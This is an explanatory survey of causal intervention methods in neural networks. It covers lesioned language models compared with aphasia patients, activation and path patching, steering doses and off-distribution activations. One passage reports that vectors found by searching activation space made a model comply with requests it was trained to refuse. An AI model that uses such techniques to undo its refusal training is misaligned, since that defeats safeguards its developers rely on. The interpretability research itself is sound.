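When removing a part changes the output, the part has a causal influence on it, at least for those inputs and that replacement value. A part can also have a causal influence when removing it changes nothing. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain a widely used philosophical account on which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. One intervention that changes Y is therefore enough to show that X is a cause, but an intervention that leaves Y unchanged doesn't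 rule it out. Another replacement value might have changed Y, and in a network with self-repair, other parts compensate for the removal and so don't stay fixed.

Jonas and Kording warned against concluding that a part is specialised for a task because the task depends on it. Their warning applies to the outstanding expert in Mixtral, which matters for recognising languages and naming capitals as well as for arithmetic. An experimenter who had tested only arithmetic might have called it an arithmetic expert.

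A network sometimes substitutes something else for what the removed part supplied. Dixit and colleagues removed filters from a network that generates pictures of faces. Without the filters that contributed most to teeth, the network replaced an open smile with a plausible closed-lip one. When they removed the filters for eyes as well, it left a dark patch around the eyes. Someone who judged the faces only by their realism would have concluded that the teeth filters did nothing.

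Self-repair makes it hard to say which layer is responsible for an output, a question McGrath and colleagues leave open. Suppose layer 18 adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and layer 20 adds nothing, but layer 20 would add 1.4 if layer 18 were missing. Removing layer 18 lowers the logit by only 0.6 and removing layer 20 doesn't change it, so neither looks very important, even though layer 18 supplied the full 2. An experimenter can measure layer 18's full contribution by removing it while holding layer 20 at its normal output.

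## Damaged language models compared with stroke patients

Aphasia is an impairment of language caused by brain damage, most often a stroke. Neurologists have studied it since the nineteenth century to learn which parts of the brain support language. In 2026, researchers at the University of South Carolina released several studies in which they damaged a language model, gave it the same tests as people with aphasia, and compared the mistakes. They want to know whether the damaged model's language problems resemble aphasia. They also hope a damaged model could one day stand in for a particular patient when therapists compare treatments.

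### Picture naming and its errors

Nearly everyone with aphasia has trouble finding words, so clinicians often ask patients to name pictures, such as the 175 in the Philadelphia Naming Test. For these studies, the kind of mistake a patient makes matters as well as the number.

| Response | Relation to the right word | Example for "butterfly" |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic error | Similar meaning | "moth" |
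| Formal error | Similar sound | "buttercup" |
| Mixed error | Similar meaning and sound | "dragonfly" |
| Unrelated error | A real word with neither | "table" |
| Neologism | Not a real word | "flitterfly" |
| No response | Silence, a description or "I don't know" | |

Some researchers split the invented words in two. They call those that sound like the target nonwords, and keep "neologism" for those that don't.

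In Gary Dell's influential theory of naming, a speaker first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. Semantic errors point to a problem at the first stage, and formal errors and nonwords to a problem at the second. Dell tested the theory by damaging small networks, but they contained only a few dozen words, and he had built the two stages into them. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, argue that building in the stages makes the evidence circular. A model that engineers trained for other purposes would be a more independent test.

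### How the researchers damage the model

The group's three studies discussed here all use LLaVA 1.6, a model that can answer questions about pictures. One of its networks converts the picture into a form that its language model, Vicuna, can use, and Vicuna produces the answer. Vicuna has 13 billion parameters in 40 layers. The researchers damage only Vicuna, because people with aphasia can usually still recognise objects.

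The researchers damage one layer at a time. In the two later studies, they randomly select 10% to 100% of the layer's 5,120 units and apply the noise described in the first section, which multiplies each of those units' weights by 1 + ε. They set σ, the standard deviation of ε, to ten levels from 1.1 to 2.0. The 40 layers, ten proportions and ten noise levels give 4,000 settings. Repeating each setting with 50 random seeds, which determine the units and the noise, produces 200,000 damaged versions of the model.

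These are large amounts of noise. When σ is 1.5, ε falls below −1 about a quarter of the time, and the weight then changes sign, whereas a stroke doesn't turn excitatory connections into inhibitory ones. The typical size of the weights also grows, by a factor of √(1 + 1.5²), or about 1.8. The noise therefore scrambles connections without weakening them on average, although the group likens it to the weakened connections in Dell's theory.

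Noise allows milder damage than deletion, and it also matched patients better. In an early comparison with 81 patients, noise reproduced at least six of seven response rates for 81% of the patients on average, compared with 56% and 54% for two versions of deletion. The researchers chose noise partly because of this match, which is reasonable when the goal is to imitate patients but makes a good match in later studies less surprising. Deletion also offers fewer kinds of damage to try because it has no noise level to adjust.

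### Projecting the model's errors into patients' brains

The February study, *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, estimates where a patient who made the model's mistakes would have brain damage. The researchers had error records and brain scans for 214 patients who took the naming test and 184 who completed sentences. For each of 24 regions in the left hemisphere, they fitted a linear formula that uses the patient's share of each kind of error to predict how much of the region is damaged. On patients left out of the fitting, the best formula explained 26% of the variation in damage.

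They then put the damaged model's errors into the formulas, which produced an imaginary lesion for each of about 2,000 damage settings per test. To check each lesion, they found the five patients whose errors most resembled the model's and averaged their real lesions. In 67% of settings for naming and 68% for sentence completion, the imaginary lesion resembled this average more than it resembled the lesions of randomly chosen patients. The median increase in correlation was small, at 0.07 to 0.08.

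This result is weak evidence about the model, because the formulas contain only what the researchers learned from patients. Suppose that patients who make more semantic errors tend to have more damage in the temporal lobe. If someone randomly generates an error profile with many semantic errors, the formulas will predict temporal damage, and the patients with the most similar errors will tend to have it. The random profile would pass the test for the same reason the model's did. The researchers therefore needed random error profiles as a baseline, rather than random patients, and they report no such comparison.

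The same problem affects the study's most striking finding. Settings that mainly produced semantic errors led to predicted damage in the ventral stream, a set of regions associated with meaning, while settings that mainly produced sound errors led to predicted damage in the dorsal stream, which is associated with speech sounds. The paper acknowledges that this pattern may come from the patient data. It also says, correctly, that the overall match was "not guaranteed by the method", since a third of the settings failed. But formulas that explain at most a quarter of the variation would often fail with any source of errors.

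The tiny probabilities that the paper reports (below 10⁻²³ for naming) don't strengthen the evidence, because the paper calculates them as if each setting were a separate piece of evidence. All the settings are versions of one model, and many differ only slightly.

### Matching individual patients

In July, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared the errors of damaged models and patients directly, without brain scans, in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*. For each of 278 patients with naming results, they searched for a damaged model that gave about the same number of responses in each of seven classes (the six in the table and correct answers).

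Damage produced recognisable errors, such as "corn" for peas and "pencil" for a pen. Mild damage to the later layers mostly caused semantic errors, and heavier damage caused invented words. Damage to the first ten layers quickly left the model unable to answer sensibly. On average, the model named 20% of the pictures correctly when the first layer was damaged and 72% when the last one was. The February study, by contrast, had reported that the early layers were relatively robust. The two studies used different ranges of noise, which may explain the conflict, but the conflict makes it harder to assign functions to layers.

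The search found a damaged model matching at least six of the seven classes for 97.8% of patients, and all seven for 79.5%. How impressive these figures are depends on how strict the criterion for a match was. The researchers counted a class as matched if the model's and patient's scores differed by no more than two standard deviations, based on how much people's scores vary when they retake the test. For neologisms (invented words), this allowed a difference of about 23 responses. The average patient produced 14, so a model that produced none would still match the average patient.

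The search was also enormous. If only one damaged model in 10,000 happened to match a given patient, a search through 200,000 independent ones would almost certainly find a match. The study's own figures show how much the success rate depends on the search:

| How the researchers chose the damaged model | Patients matched on at least six classes |
|---|---|
| One at random | 13.4% |
| The best of five artificial error profiles | 25.8% |
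| The best of five at random | 34.9% |
| The patient's best setting, with a typical seed | 55.8% |
| The best of 4,000 settings, averaged over seeds | 90.9% |
| The best of all 200,000 | 97.8% |

The artificial profiles are the random baseline that the February study lacked. The researchers generated them from the statistics of the model's errors without running the model. When damaged models and artificial profiles each got five tries, the damaged models did better by a factor of 1.35. This is a fair comparison, and it suggests that the model's errors occur in somewhat patient-like combinations. The advantage disappeared when a match required only five classes. It is also unclear what the factor of 1.35 measures, because the paper describes the artificial profiles inconsistently. According to the main text, they do not reflect which errors tend to occur together, but according to the supplement,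 they do.

Yang, Guan and colleagues nevertheless cite these baselines as evidence that the 97.8% reflects real structure. Their comparison sets the best of 200,000 tries against the best of five. A fair baseline would be the best of 200,000 artificial profiles, which might also match nearly everyone.

The study includes a localizer control, adapted from a method used to find language units in other models. The team identified the units whose activity differed most between pictures and damaged those instead of random ones. With a typical seed, the success rate was 58.3%, against 59.4% for random units. The choice of units therefore made almost no difference to the overall rate, whereas the location of a stroke matters a great deal. But the control is weak at high levels of damage, because the two sets of units are mostly the same when 90% of a layer is damaged and identical at 100%.

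Formal errors made up at most about 8% of the model's responses on average, even in the most susceptible layer, compared with 38% among aphasia patients for whom they were the main problem. Four of the six patients the search failed to match were in this group. Vicuna builds its answers from written tokens, so it has no direct way to look up words that sound alike.

### Whether the same pictures are difficult

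A model could match a patient's totals exactly while failing on different pictures. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues therefore compared models and patients picture by picture. They used 165,375 responses from 88 patients, most of whom had taken the test many times, and about 37 million naming attempts by damaged versions of LLaVA. They also separated nonwords from neologisms, giving eight classes of response.

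They predicted from the model's design that errors in selecting a word by meaning would occur on the same pictures in the model and in patients. They expected no such match for formal errors and neologisms, because the model doesn't assemble sounds. They made no firm prediction for nonwords or missing responses. The formal-error prediction was not entirely new, since the July study had already found that the model rarely makes such errors.

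For six classes of response, the pictures that were difficult for patients also tended to be difficult for the model, with rank correlations from 0.32 for semantic errors to 0.50 for correct answers. The correlations for two other classes, formal errors (0.11) and neologisms (0.08), were not distinguishable from zero. Before damage, the correlation for correct answers was 0.13, so most of the similarity appeared only when the researchers added noise. For pictures left out of the fitting, the model's predictions of how difficult patients would find them had a correlation of 0.30 with the patients' results, which accounts for about 9% of the variation.

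This is better evidence than matching totals, because the researchers averaged over the damage settings instead of picking the best one for each patient. But differences between the words could explain much of it. Both the patients and the model did badly on "stethoscope" and "microscope", which are rarer words than "key" or "eye". A system that learned English from almost any source would probably do worse on rare words, whatever its internal organisation.

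The kinds of error matched much less well. The model's most common error differed from the patients' on every picture except those where both mostly failed to respond. The nonwords are also a problem for the simple version of the argument, because in Dell's theory they arise at the sound stage, yet they occurred on similar pictures in patients and in a model without that stage. The researchers conclude that difficulty with meaning determines which words break down into nonwords. That may be right, but they added this explanation after seeing the result.

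The model tended to match mildly affected patients least well. The paper reports a correlation of −0.75 between the quality of the match and a patient's language score, and high scores mean mild aphasia. This may be simply because mildly affected patients make few errors for the model to match. The paper misreads the correlation, saying that the model matched severely affected patients least well, and takes this as further evidence that the model lacks a sound stage.

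The most serious difficulty came with four smaller vision-language models, each with seven billion parameters. Their correct answers still correlated with those of patients, at 0.21 to 0.27, but only one or two of the eight classes matched in each model. Even the correlations for correct answers are weaker evidence than they appear, because each comes from the best of thousands of settings.

The smaller models ran on different software, so the team also ran the original 13-billion-parameter model on it. The original model lost the six-class pattern too, so the researchers rightly say that they can't attribute the loss to the smaller models' size. But the result also shows that their central finding depends on which software ran the experiment, and they leave further comparisons to a separate paper. Until someone explains the difference, the division between meaning errors and sound errors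 could be a product of the software.

### Shared authors, patients and models

The three studies are not independent, because nine researchers co-wrote all three and all three rely mainly on the same model. The February and July studies both draw on a University of South Carolina database of 410 patients, so they probably share many patients. The 88 patients in the picture-by-picture study come from a treatment trial at the same centre, and some may also be in the other two studies. The February paper discloses that two of its authors own stakes in companies that hold patents on the method. The other two papers declare no competing interests, but both list two authors as affiliated with one of those companies, ALLT.AI.

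Yang, Guan and colleagues report that other groups have reached mixed conclusions. Roll and colleagues damaged five text-only models and found that the models' symptoms were largely unlike human aphasia. They warned against treating a rough resemblance to one type of aphasia as a replication of it. Wang and colleagues removed experts from mixture-of-experts models, the same kind of model as Mixtral, and obtained profiles resembling Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. They checked these profiles against recordings of patients and a standard clinical test. In response to Roll's warning, the South Carolina group says that its own work matches individual patients, uses graded damage, and makes claims only about outputs.

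### From similar errors to similar organisation

The July study provides a good reason to doubt that matching errors after damage are good evidence that a language model and a brain process language in similar ways. For each of six patients, the researchers selected a damage setting in two ways, once for its best result and once for its typical result. The settings selected each way reproduced at least six classes for all six patients, but they could differ greatly. One patient's errors matched damage to 10% of layer 10 with little noise, and also damage to 30% of layer 34 with much more noise. If an error profile doesn't reveal which part of a single model is damaged, it can hardly show that the model and a brain have corresponding parts.

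Errors with the same label can also have different causes. According to the February study, a patient who says nothing may be trying and failing to retrieve a word, whereas a heavily damaged model may have stopped producing usable text. Yang, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that "a correspondence of outputs does not imply a correspondence of mechanisms" and present a patient's setting as a compact description of behaviour, not a claim about the lesion.

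Testing predictions on new data would make even that description more convincing. So far, the researchers have chosen each patient's setting using the same scores they then try to match. They could instead choose it from one naming session, then predict which pictures the patient will miss in the next session or how well the patient will complete sentences. The early signs for treatment are not encouraging, since among 68 patients with at least four sessions, those who improved did not move reliably towards settings with less noise.

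A double dissociation between semantic errors and sound errors within the model would rule out the possibility that every layer fails in the same way, although, as the microprocessor experiment showed, it would not prove that the model has separate stages for meaning and sound. The picture-by-picture study describes a related analysis by Guan and colleagues that found half of this pattern. Damage to a group of deep layers favoured sound errors, and the result held up on separate data, but they found no statistically significant group that favoured semantic errors.

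Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues propose a more direct test by adding a component trained on speech sounds to a vision-language model. If their explanation is correct, the enlarged model, when damaged, should make formal errors on the same pictures as patients. If a damaged model trained only on text did so, that would cast serious doubt on their explanation.

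## Stimulating one part of a network and recording another

Lesions and ablations remove activity, whereas optogenetics and TMS can also add it at one site while the experimenter records what happens elsewhere. Artificial networks allow two versions of this experiment. In activation patching, the experimenter replaces a part's activation with the one it had on a different input. In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to an activation and can vary the amount.

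### Activation patching with one pair of prompts

Suppose we want to find the parts of a language model that recall where a landmark is. *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in", which differ only in the landmark. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation of one part, such as the MLP in one layer, with the saved one.
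3. Let the later layers run normally, so that they respond to the change.
4. Compare the logits for "Rome" and "Paris" with those from an ordinary Colosseum run.
5. Repeat for every other part of interest.

To take some invented numbers, suppose the logit for "Rome" is 4 higher than the logit for "Paris" in the ordinary Colosseum run and 4 lower in the Louvre run. After the patch, "Rome" leads by only 1. The two runs were 8 apart and the patch closed 3 of that, so its effect is

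(4 − 1) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.375

A score of 1 would mean that the patched part alone had turned the Colosseum answer into the Louvre answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying networks that score answers by how much people would like them, instead divides by the original lead. This gives 3/4 for the same patch, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

The pair of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" would locate the parts that track the language. Patching between a prompt that asks for the Colosseum's city and one that asks for its country would locate the parts that select which fact to retrieve. Ablating a part removes all of this information at once, while a patch changes only what differs between the prompts. Patching therefore misses any part that does the same thing for both prompts. If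 one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks which country Joe Biden leads, patching won't find a part that only registers that the answer should be a country.

### Restoring and corrupting

The patch above tests whether a part is necessary for the answer "Rome" by putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run to see what spoils that answer. An experimenter can also test whether a part is sufficient by doing the reverse, putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run to see what restores "Rome".

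These tests can give opposite results. Take a part C that receives input from A and B:

| How C works | Corrupting A alone | Restoring A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Spoils the answer | Has no effect |
| C needs only one of them | Has no effect | Restores the answer |

An attention head that depends on an earlier head's output is an example of the first row. Heads that take over from one another are an example of the second, so the effect of corrupting one of them understates its importance.

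Restoring also makes it easy to overlook the earlier parts of a chain. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two parts. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", even though the head is still processing the wrong words, because the neuron's saved activation already reflects the head's output in the other run. Corrupting the head would show that it is also important.

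### Measuring the output

Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits to other measures of the output. Each component adds its result to the residual stream, so it can easily shift this difference by a fixed amount, regardless of the other components. Probabilities change less regularly, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even less suitable for exploring a network, because it changes only when the leading answer changes. If ten components each contribute a little, an experiment that measures accuracy may attribute the whole effect to the one that happens to change that answer.

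The logit difference can also mislead. Suppose an experimenter tries to restore "Rome" in the Louvre run, where it trails by 4, and the patch disrupts the model so badly that both logits end up equal. The difference has risen from −4 to 0, so the patch scores 0.5 and appears to have restored half of the answer. Checking the two logits separately would usually reveal the disruption.

### From drug trials to language models

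Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a set of methods for finding how a cause produces its effect. For example, a drug might act on a disease directly, but it might also give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them might affect the disease too. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) treated a language model's neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps, like the aspirin, to find which ones carry gender bias from the prompt to the answer.

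Given "The nurse said that", the GPT-2 model in their example gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, and the ratio rose to 13.1. The total effect was therefore 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The effect looks so large partly because it is a ratio of ratios. The difference between the logits for "he" and "she" changed by about 4.5.

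To measure the indirect effect through a neuron, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and gave the neuron the activation it would have had with "man", which is the same technique as activation patching. To measure the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" but held the neuron at its "nurse" value.

They found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear.

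Two years later, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a different kind of corrupted run to investigate where GPT models store facts. Their method, causal tracing, added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's words, so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored one saved activation at a time and checked whether the answer returned. This method needs no second prompt, but its results depend heavily on the amount of noise. Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda later found that with slightly less noise than Meng's team used, the model could still give the right answer. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, researchers have largely stopped using noise for this purpose.

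### Following a single route

A patch normally affects everything downstream, so it measures total influence, whereas path patching measures only the influence along a chosen route. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) explain the method by imagining a separate copy of the input for every route through the network. The experimenter can then change one copy without changing the others.

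In the three-unit example from the first section, B = 2A and C = B − 1.5A. If A₁ is the copy of A that goes to B and A₂ is the copy that goes straight to C, then

C = 2A₁ − 1.5A₂

We start from a run in which A is 1 and take the replacement values from a run in which A is 2.

| Route patched | A₁ | A₂ | C | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | |
| Direct | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1.5 |
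| Through B | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | +2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |

Path patching recovers the direct influence of −1.5 and the indirect influence of +2, which add up to the total of 0.5 because the rules are linear. In a nonlinear network, the influence of one route depends on the activity in the other routes. Suppose C can't fall below zero, as is true of many artificial units. Patching the direct route then lowers C only from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. Patching the route through B still raises C by 2, and patching both still raises it by 0.5, so the separate changes no longer add up to the combined change. If we patch the route through B first, patching the direct route as well lowers C from 2.5 to 1, and the direct influence is −1.5 again.

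Researchers also have to decide which influences count as direct. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced path patching for language models, measured one attention head's influence on another by freezing the remaining heads at their ordinary activations while letting the MLPs recalculate. Its "direct" influence therefore includes any influence that passes through an MLP.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test a well-known explanation of how a small transformer repeats phrases. If a text contains "Nathan" and later another "N", the model predicts "athan". According to this explanation, one attention head records which token came before each token, and a head in the next layer uses this to find the earlier "N" and copy what followed it. If this is right, some routes into the second layer's copying heads should be unimportant. The researchers replaced the activity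 on all of those routes and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A score of 100% means the predictions are just as good on every example, and 0% means the explanation does no better than assuming the copying heads are irrelevant.

The standard account scored 28.2%. Adding some routes through other heads in the first layer raised the score to 48.6%. A few successful patches would have confirmed that the heads in the standard account matter, but not shown how much the account leaves out.

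### Steering and the size of the dose

In steering, the experimenter replaces an activation h with

h + αv

where v is a vector and α is the dose. Often v is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of text, such as polite and rude replies. This is closer to electrical or magnetic stimulation than patching is, because the experimenter can turn the dose up gradually.

The response to a larger dose is not proportional, even in a simple case. Before each part of a transformer reads the residual stream, the network typically rescales the stream to a standard size. Suppose h has length 10, and v has length 1 and is at right angles to h. After rescaling the sum to length 1, the original activation and the added vector have these lengths:

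| Dose α | Original activation | Added vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.995 |

At a low dose, the network receives the original information with a small addition. At a very high dose, it receives little besides the added vector, so the experimenter has largely erased the original activation as well as stimulating the network. If the residual stream vector were twice as long at a later layer, the same dose would be half as strong relative to it.

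In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models use their internal representation of quantity when they compare amounts. Cacioli used a statistical fit to find the direction in which each layer's activations change as a number gets larger, then added a vector in that direction at four strengths while models answered 200 comparison questions, and recorded how much the probability of their answers shifted. Vectors in ten random directions served as a control, which is essential because any large enough vector will change the output.

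In early layers, the quantity direction had 4.1 times the effect of random directions, but in later layers only 1.2 times, although those layers represented quantity most clearly. A researcher who only recorded activations would probably have picked the wrong layers. The effect may also have been smaller in later layers because a vector added late has fewer layers left in which to act, or because the directions are uncertain. Cacioli fitted 26 numbers using 4,096 dimensions, so the fit was perfect at every layer and could not be used to compare layers. As a check, Cacioli compared the quantity direction with the main axis along which the activations varied.

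Experimenters can also increase a dose until it has an effect. TMS operators do this to find the weakest pulse that makes a muscle twitch. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) measures the smallest perturbation that changes a language model's top-ranked token, and uses it with other measurements to estimate how far to trust the model's answer.

These thresholds exist partly because some changes to a transformer's activations affect its output much more than others. Jett Janiak and colleagues reported in 2024 that the residual stream has stable regions, where changing the activation barely affects the output. The output changes sharply at the boundaries between regions. An experimenter who tried only small doses could therefore conclude that a part has no influence when a slightly larger dose would have changed the output.

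Andrew Mack and Alexander Turner (2024) used a computer search to find directions rather than choosing one in advance. The search looked for vectors that, when added at an early layer, change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. They fixed the vector's length because the search could otherwise increase the effect by making the vector longer. Some of the vectors they found produced coherent behaviour that the model didn't normally show, including compliance with requests it had been trained to refuse. The method is useful for discovering what a network can do, but it provides little evidence about how one layer typically influences another, because the vectors are chosen for their unusually large effects.

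### Asking the model what it noticed

Neurosurgeons can stimulate a patch of an awake patient's cortex and ask what the patient feels. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, tried something similar with the company's Claude models. He obtained a vector for a concept by comparing a model's activations for the concept's name with its activations for other words. He then added the vector to the model's activations while it answered whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

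With the best layer and dose, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. It detected nothing when the dose was too low, and the concept tended to dominate its answers when the dose was too high. The model sometimes reported that something was unusual before it had written anything about the concept, so in those cases it couldn't have inferred this from its own text.

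This is good evidence that the injected vector can influence both the subject of the model's answer and the model's report about itself. It is weaker evidence about how models report on their ordinary activity, because an injected vector is unusual. The model may be able to detect that something is abnormal without being able to describe its normal states.

### From one output to a complete map

Most of these experiments measure one output. Vig and colleagues, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and Cacioli all measure an intervention's effect on the model's predictions. A perturbation map like the one for the worm would also require measuring how perturbing each part affects every other part.

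Measuring the total influences would not take much compute. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Researchers can record the response of every later head in one patched run, so 144 patched runs would fill the table for one pair of prompts. Measuring direct influences takes more work because each of the 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers needs its own path patch. Researchers can save time by estimating the effects from gradients instead.

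The table would be harder to interpret. A neuron in the worm's head has one level of activity at a time, but an attention head produces a long vector for every token. The researcher would have to reduce each change to a single number, perhaps its length, which wouldn't show whether the change was helpful or harmful. The map would also apply to only one pair of prompts, because a head that matters for landmarks may do nothing for arithmetic. Luo and colleagues produced complete maps with their surrogate brains, but they represented each region with a single number and aimed to describe the brain at rest.

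*Chaos in reason* (2026) takes a step towards recording more than the output by following a small perturbation through a language model and separating how attention, MLPs, normalisation and the residual connection contribute to its growth or decay. It also estimates Lyapunov exponents, which describe how quickly two nearly identical states move apart. If the exponent is λ, a small initial gap d becomes roughly d × e^(λn) after n steps, so the gap grows when λ is positive. The paper argues that language models show several signs of chaos. These numbers summarise how sensitive the network is, but they don't identify which part influences which.

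### Could a language model have a complexity index?

The perturbational complexity index measures how varied and widespread the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. A literature search in October 2026 found no study that had calculated it for a language model. The closest study, *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models* (2026), uses Ψ, another index from consciousness research. According to *Quantifying the Dynamics of Consciousness using Hierarchical Integration, Organised Complexity and Metastability* (2025), Ψ describes a system's spontaneous activity, whereas the perturbational index measures how the effects of a disturbance spread.

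Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, calculated a similar index for much smaller networks, which learned to act in a simple grid world. Some of them had a "global workspace", a small shared memory through which information reached the part that chose actions. This design is based on a theory of consciousness in which the brain broadcasts selected information widely. The index was lower in these networks, although it should have been higher if it measured integration in any system. Phua's explanation is that when everything depends on the same small memory, activity in different parts becomes more alike and therefore easier to compress. Networks that fail in a disorderly way can have high complexity, so Phua also compared successful and unsuccessful trials.

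The calculation would be awkward to transfer to a language model. In the brain, experimenters apply more than 150 pulses (*State-dependent brain responsiveness, from local circuits to the whole brain*, 2025) and mark a response only where it stands out from the background variation. A language model has no such variation. Almost any perturbation will change nearly every later activation slightly, so if every change counts as a response, the table will be almost all 1s and its complexity will be close to zero, however rich the response is. The researcher could count only changes above some cutoff, but the result would depend on the cutoff. The table would also need a time axis, and a perturbation in a transformer can only reach later layers, at the same token or later ones.

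van Rooyen (2026), in *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests*, shows how a brain test can go wrong when researchers transfer it without such changes. The test asks whether responses to a faint stimulus vary smoothly or fall into two distinct states, as workspace theory predicts. Van Rooyen simulated 12,000 datasets of the kind a language model might produce, all of which varied smoothly. The statistical models from the human test found two states in 989 of them. In the worst setting, they did so in 651 of 1,000.

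The error came from treating all the items alike. In the language-model version, the items are concepts, and the stimulus is a text containing clues. If some concepts need more clues than others, a given number will be enough for some and too few for the rest, which looks like two states. A version adapted to language models made no such mistake in the 12,000 datasets and detected 599 of 600 that really had two states, though these were all easy cases. Its uncertainty estimates were still too narrow in half of the smooth settings, so van Rooyen does not consider it ready for a confirmatory test.

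### Pushing a network outside its natural range

The main objection to patching and steering is that they can produce activations that never occur when the network runs normally. The network's response to these activations may not show how it usually works.

Combining natural activations from different inputs can easily produce a pattern outside the network's natural range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all the natural activations of two units lie within a circle of radius r. One input gives activations of (r, 0), at the right edge of the circle, and another gives (0, r), at the top. Taking the first unit's value from the first input and the second unit's value from the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and well outside the circle. The researchers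 also found that three common intervention methods, including one that adds the average difference between two classes, moved activations away from their natural distribution in real networks.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised a more specific problem in 2023 with methods that search for a direction in activation space and patch only along it. They showed that such a search can find a direction that changes the answer even though the network doesn't normally use that direction.

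For example, a network might decide between "cat" and "dog" by calculating x + 2z, where a positive result means "cat". Units x and y are both 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but y doesn't affect the answer. Unit z does affect it but is always 0. Suppose we patch a dog's activations with a cat's along the direction that combines y and z equally. The cat and the dog differ by 2 in y and by 0 in z, and the patch divides this difference equally, raising both units by 1. Unit z is now 1, which never happens naturally, and the result changes from −1 to −1 + 2 = 1, so the answer becomes "cat". The patch has used the difference in y, which doesn't affect the answer, to change z, which normally doesn't vary. This can wrongly suggest that we have found where the network stores the distinction.

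Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others replied in 2024 that Makelov's definition of an illusion is too broad because it would also rule out explanations most researchers would find reasonable. They attributed the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov's team had trained and tested the method.

### When adding a vector opens a hidden pathway

Grant and colleagues found that simply adding an average difference can have a similar effect. In their example, three units read an activation with four entries, x₁ to x₄:

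unit 1 = 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = x₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄

Any unit with a negative result outputs zero. The network adds the three outputs and chooses class A if the total is positive. Class A has two natural activations, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to either class B activation changes the network's decision to A.

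| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of class A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second of class A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either of class B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First of class B, plus the vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second of class B, plus the vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the fourth row, the whole effect comes from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. An experimenter who looked only at the decision would think the vector had used the network's normal mechanism for recognising class A. In the last row, the vector does work through a normal route to class A, unit 1. Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the vector changes the decision only by opening the hidden pathway through unit 3 is therefore true of just one of the two cases.

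A hidden pathway can also do damage that appears only when the context changes. When the researchers extended this network with an input for context and a third possible answer, the same intervention produced class A in some contexts and the third answer in others, where the context alone would not have produced it. An experimenter would have to test every possible context to rule out such damage.

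### Which unnatural activations matter

Some unnatural activations are harmless. An intervention has no effect on later layers if it moves an activation in a direction they ignore, or if it changes the size of a value but not its sign and they use only the sign. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a change is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't matter for a claim about which layer affects the answer may be a serious problem for a claim about which units in that layer are responsible.

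If we avoided unnatural combinations, we also couldn't answer some questions. In the three-unit network, B is always twice A. To measure the direct influence of A on C, we had to set A to 2 while keeping B at 2, a combination that never occurs naturally. We could trust the result, −1.5, because the network's rules are linear and still apply to combinations it has never encountered. We have no such guarantee for a trained language model, where an unusual combination may separate two routes correctly or may activate a third.

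Some interventions reduce the problem. Patching from a similar prompt usually disturbs a network less than setting a part to zero, and *reward-lens* warns users about zeroing in particular. Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution, checking whether normally silent units have become active, and repeating the test in different contexts.

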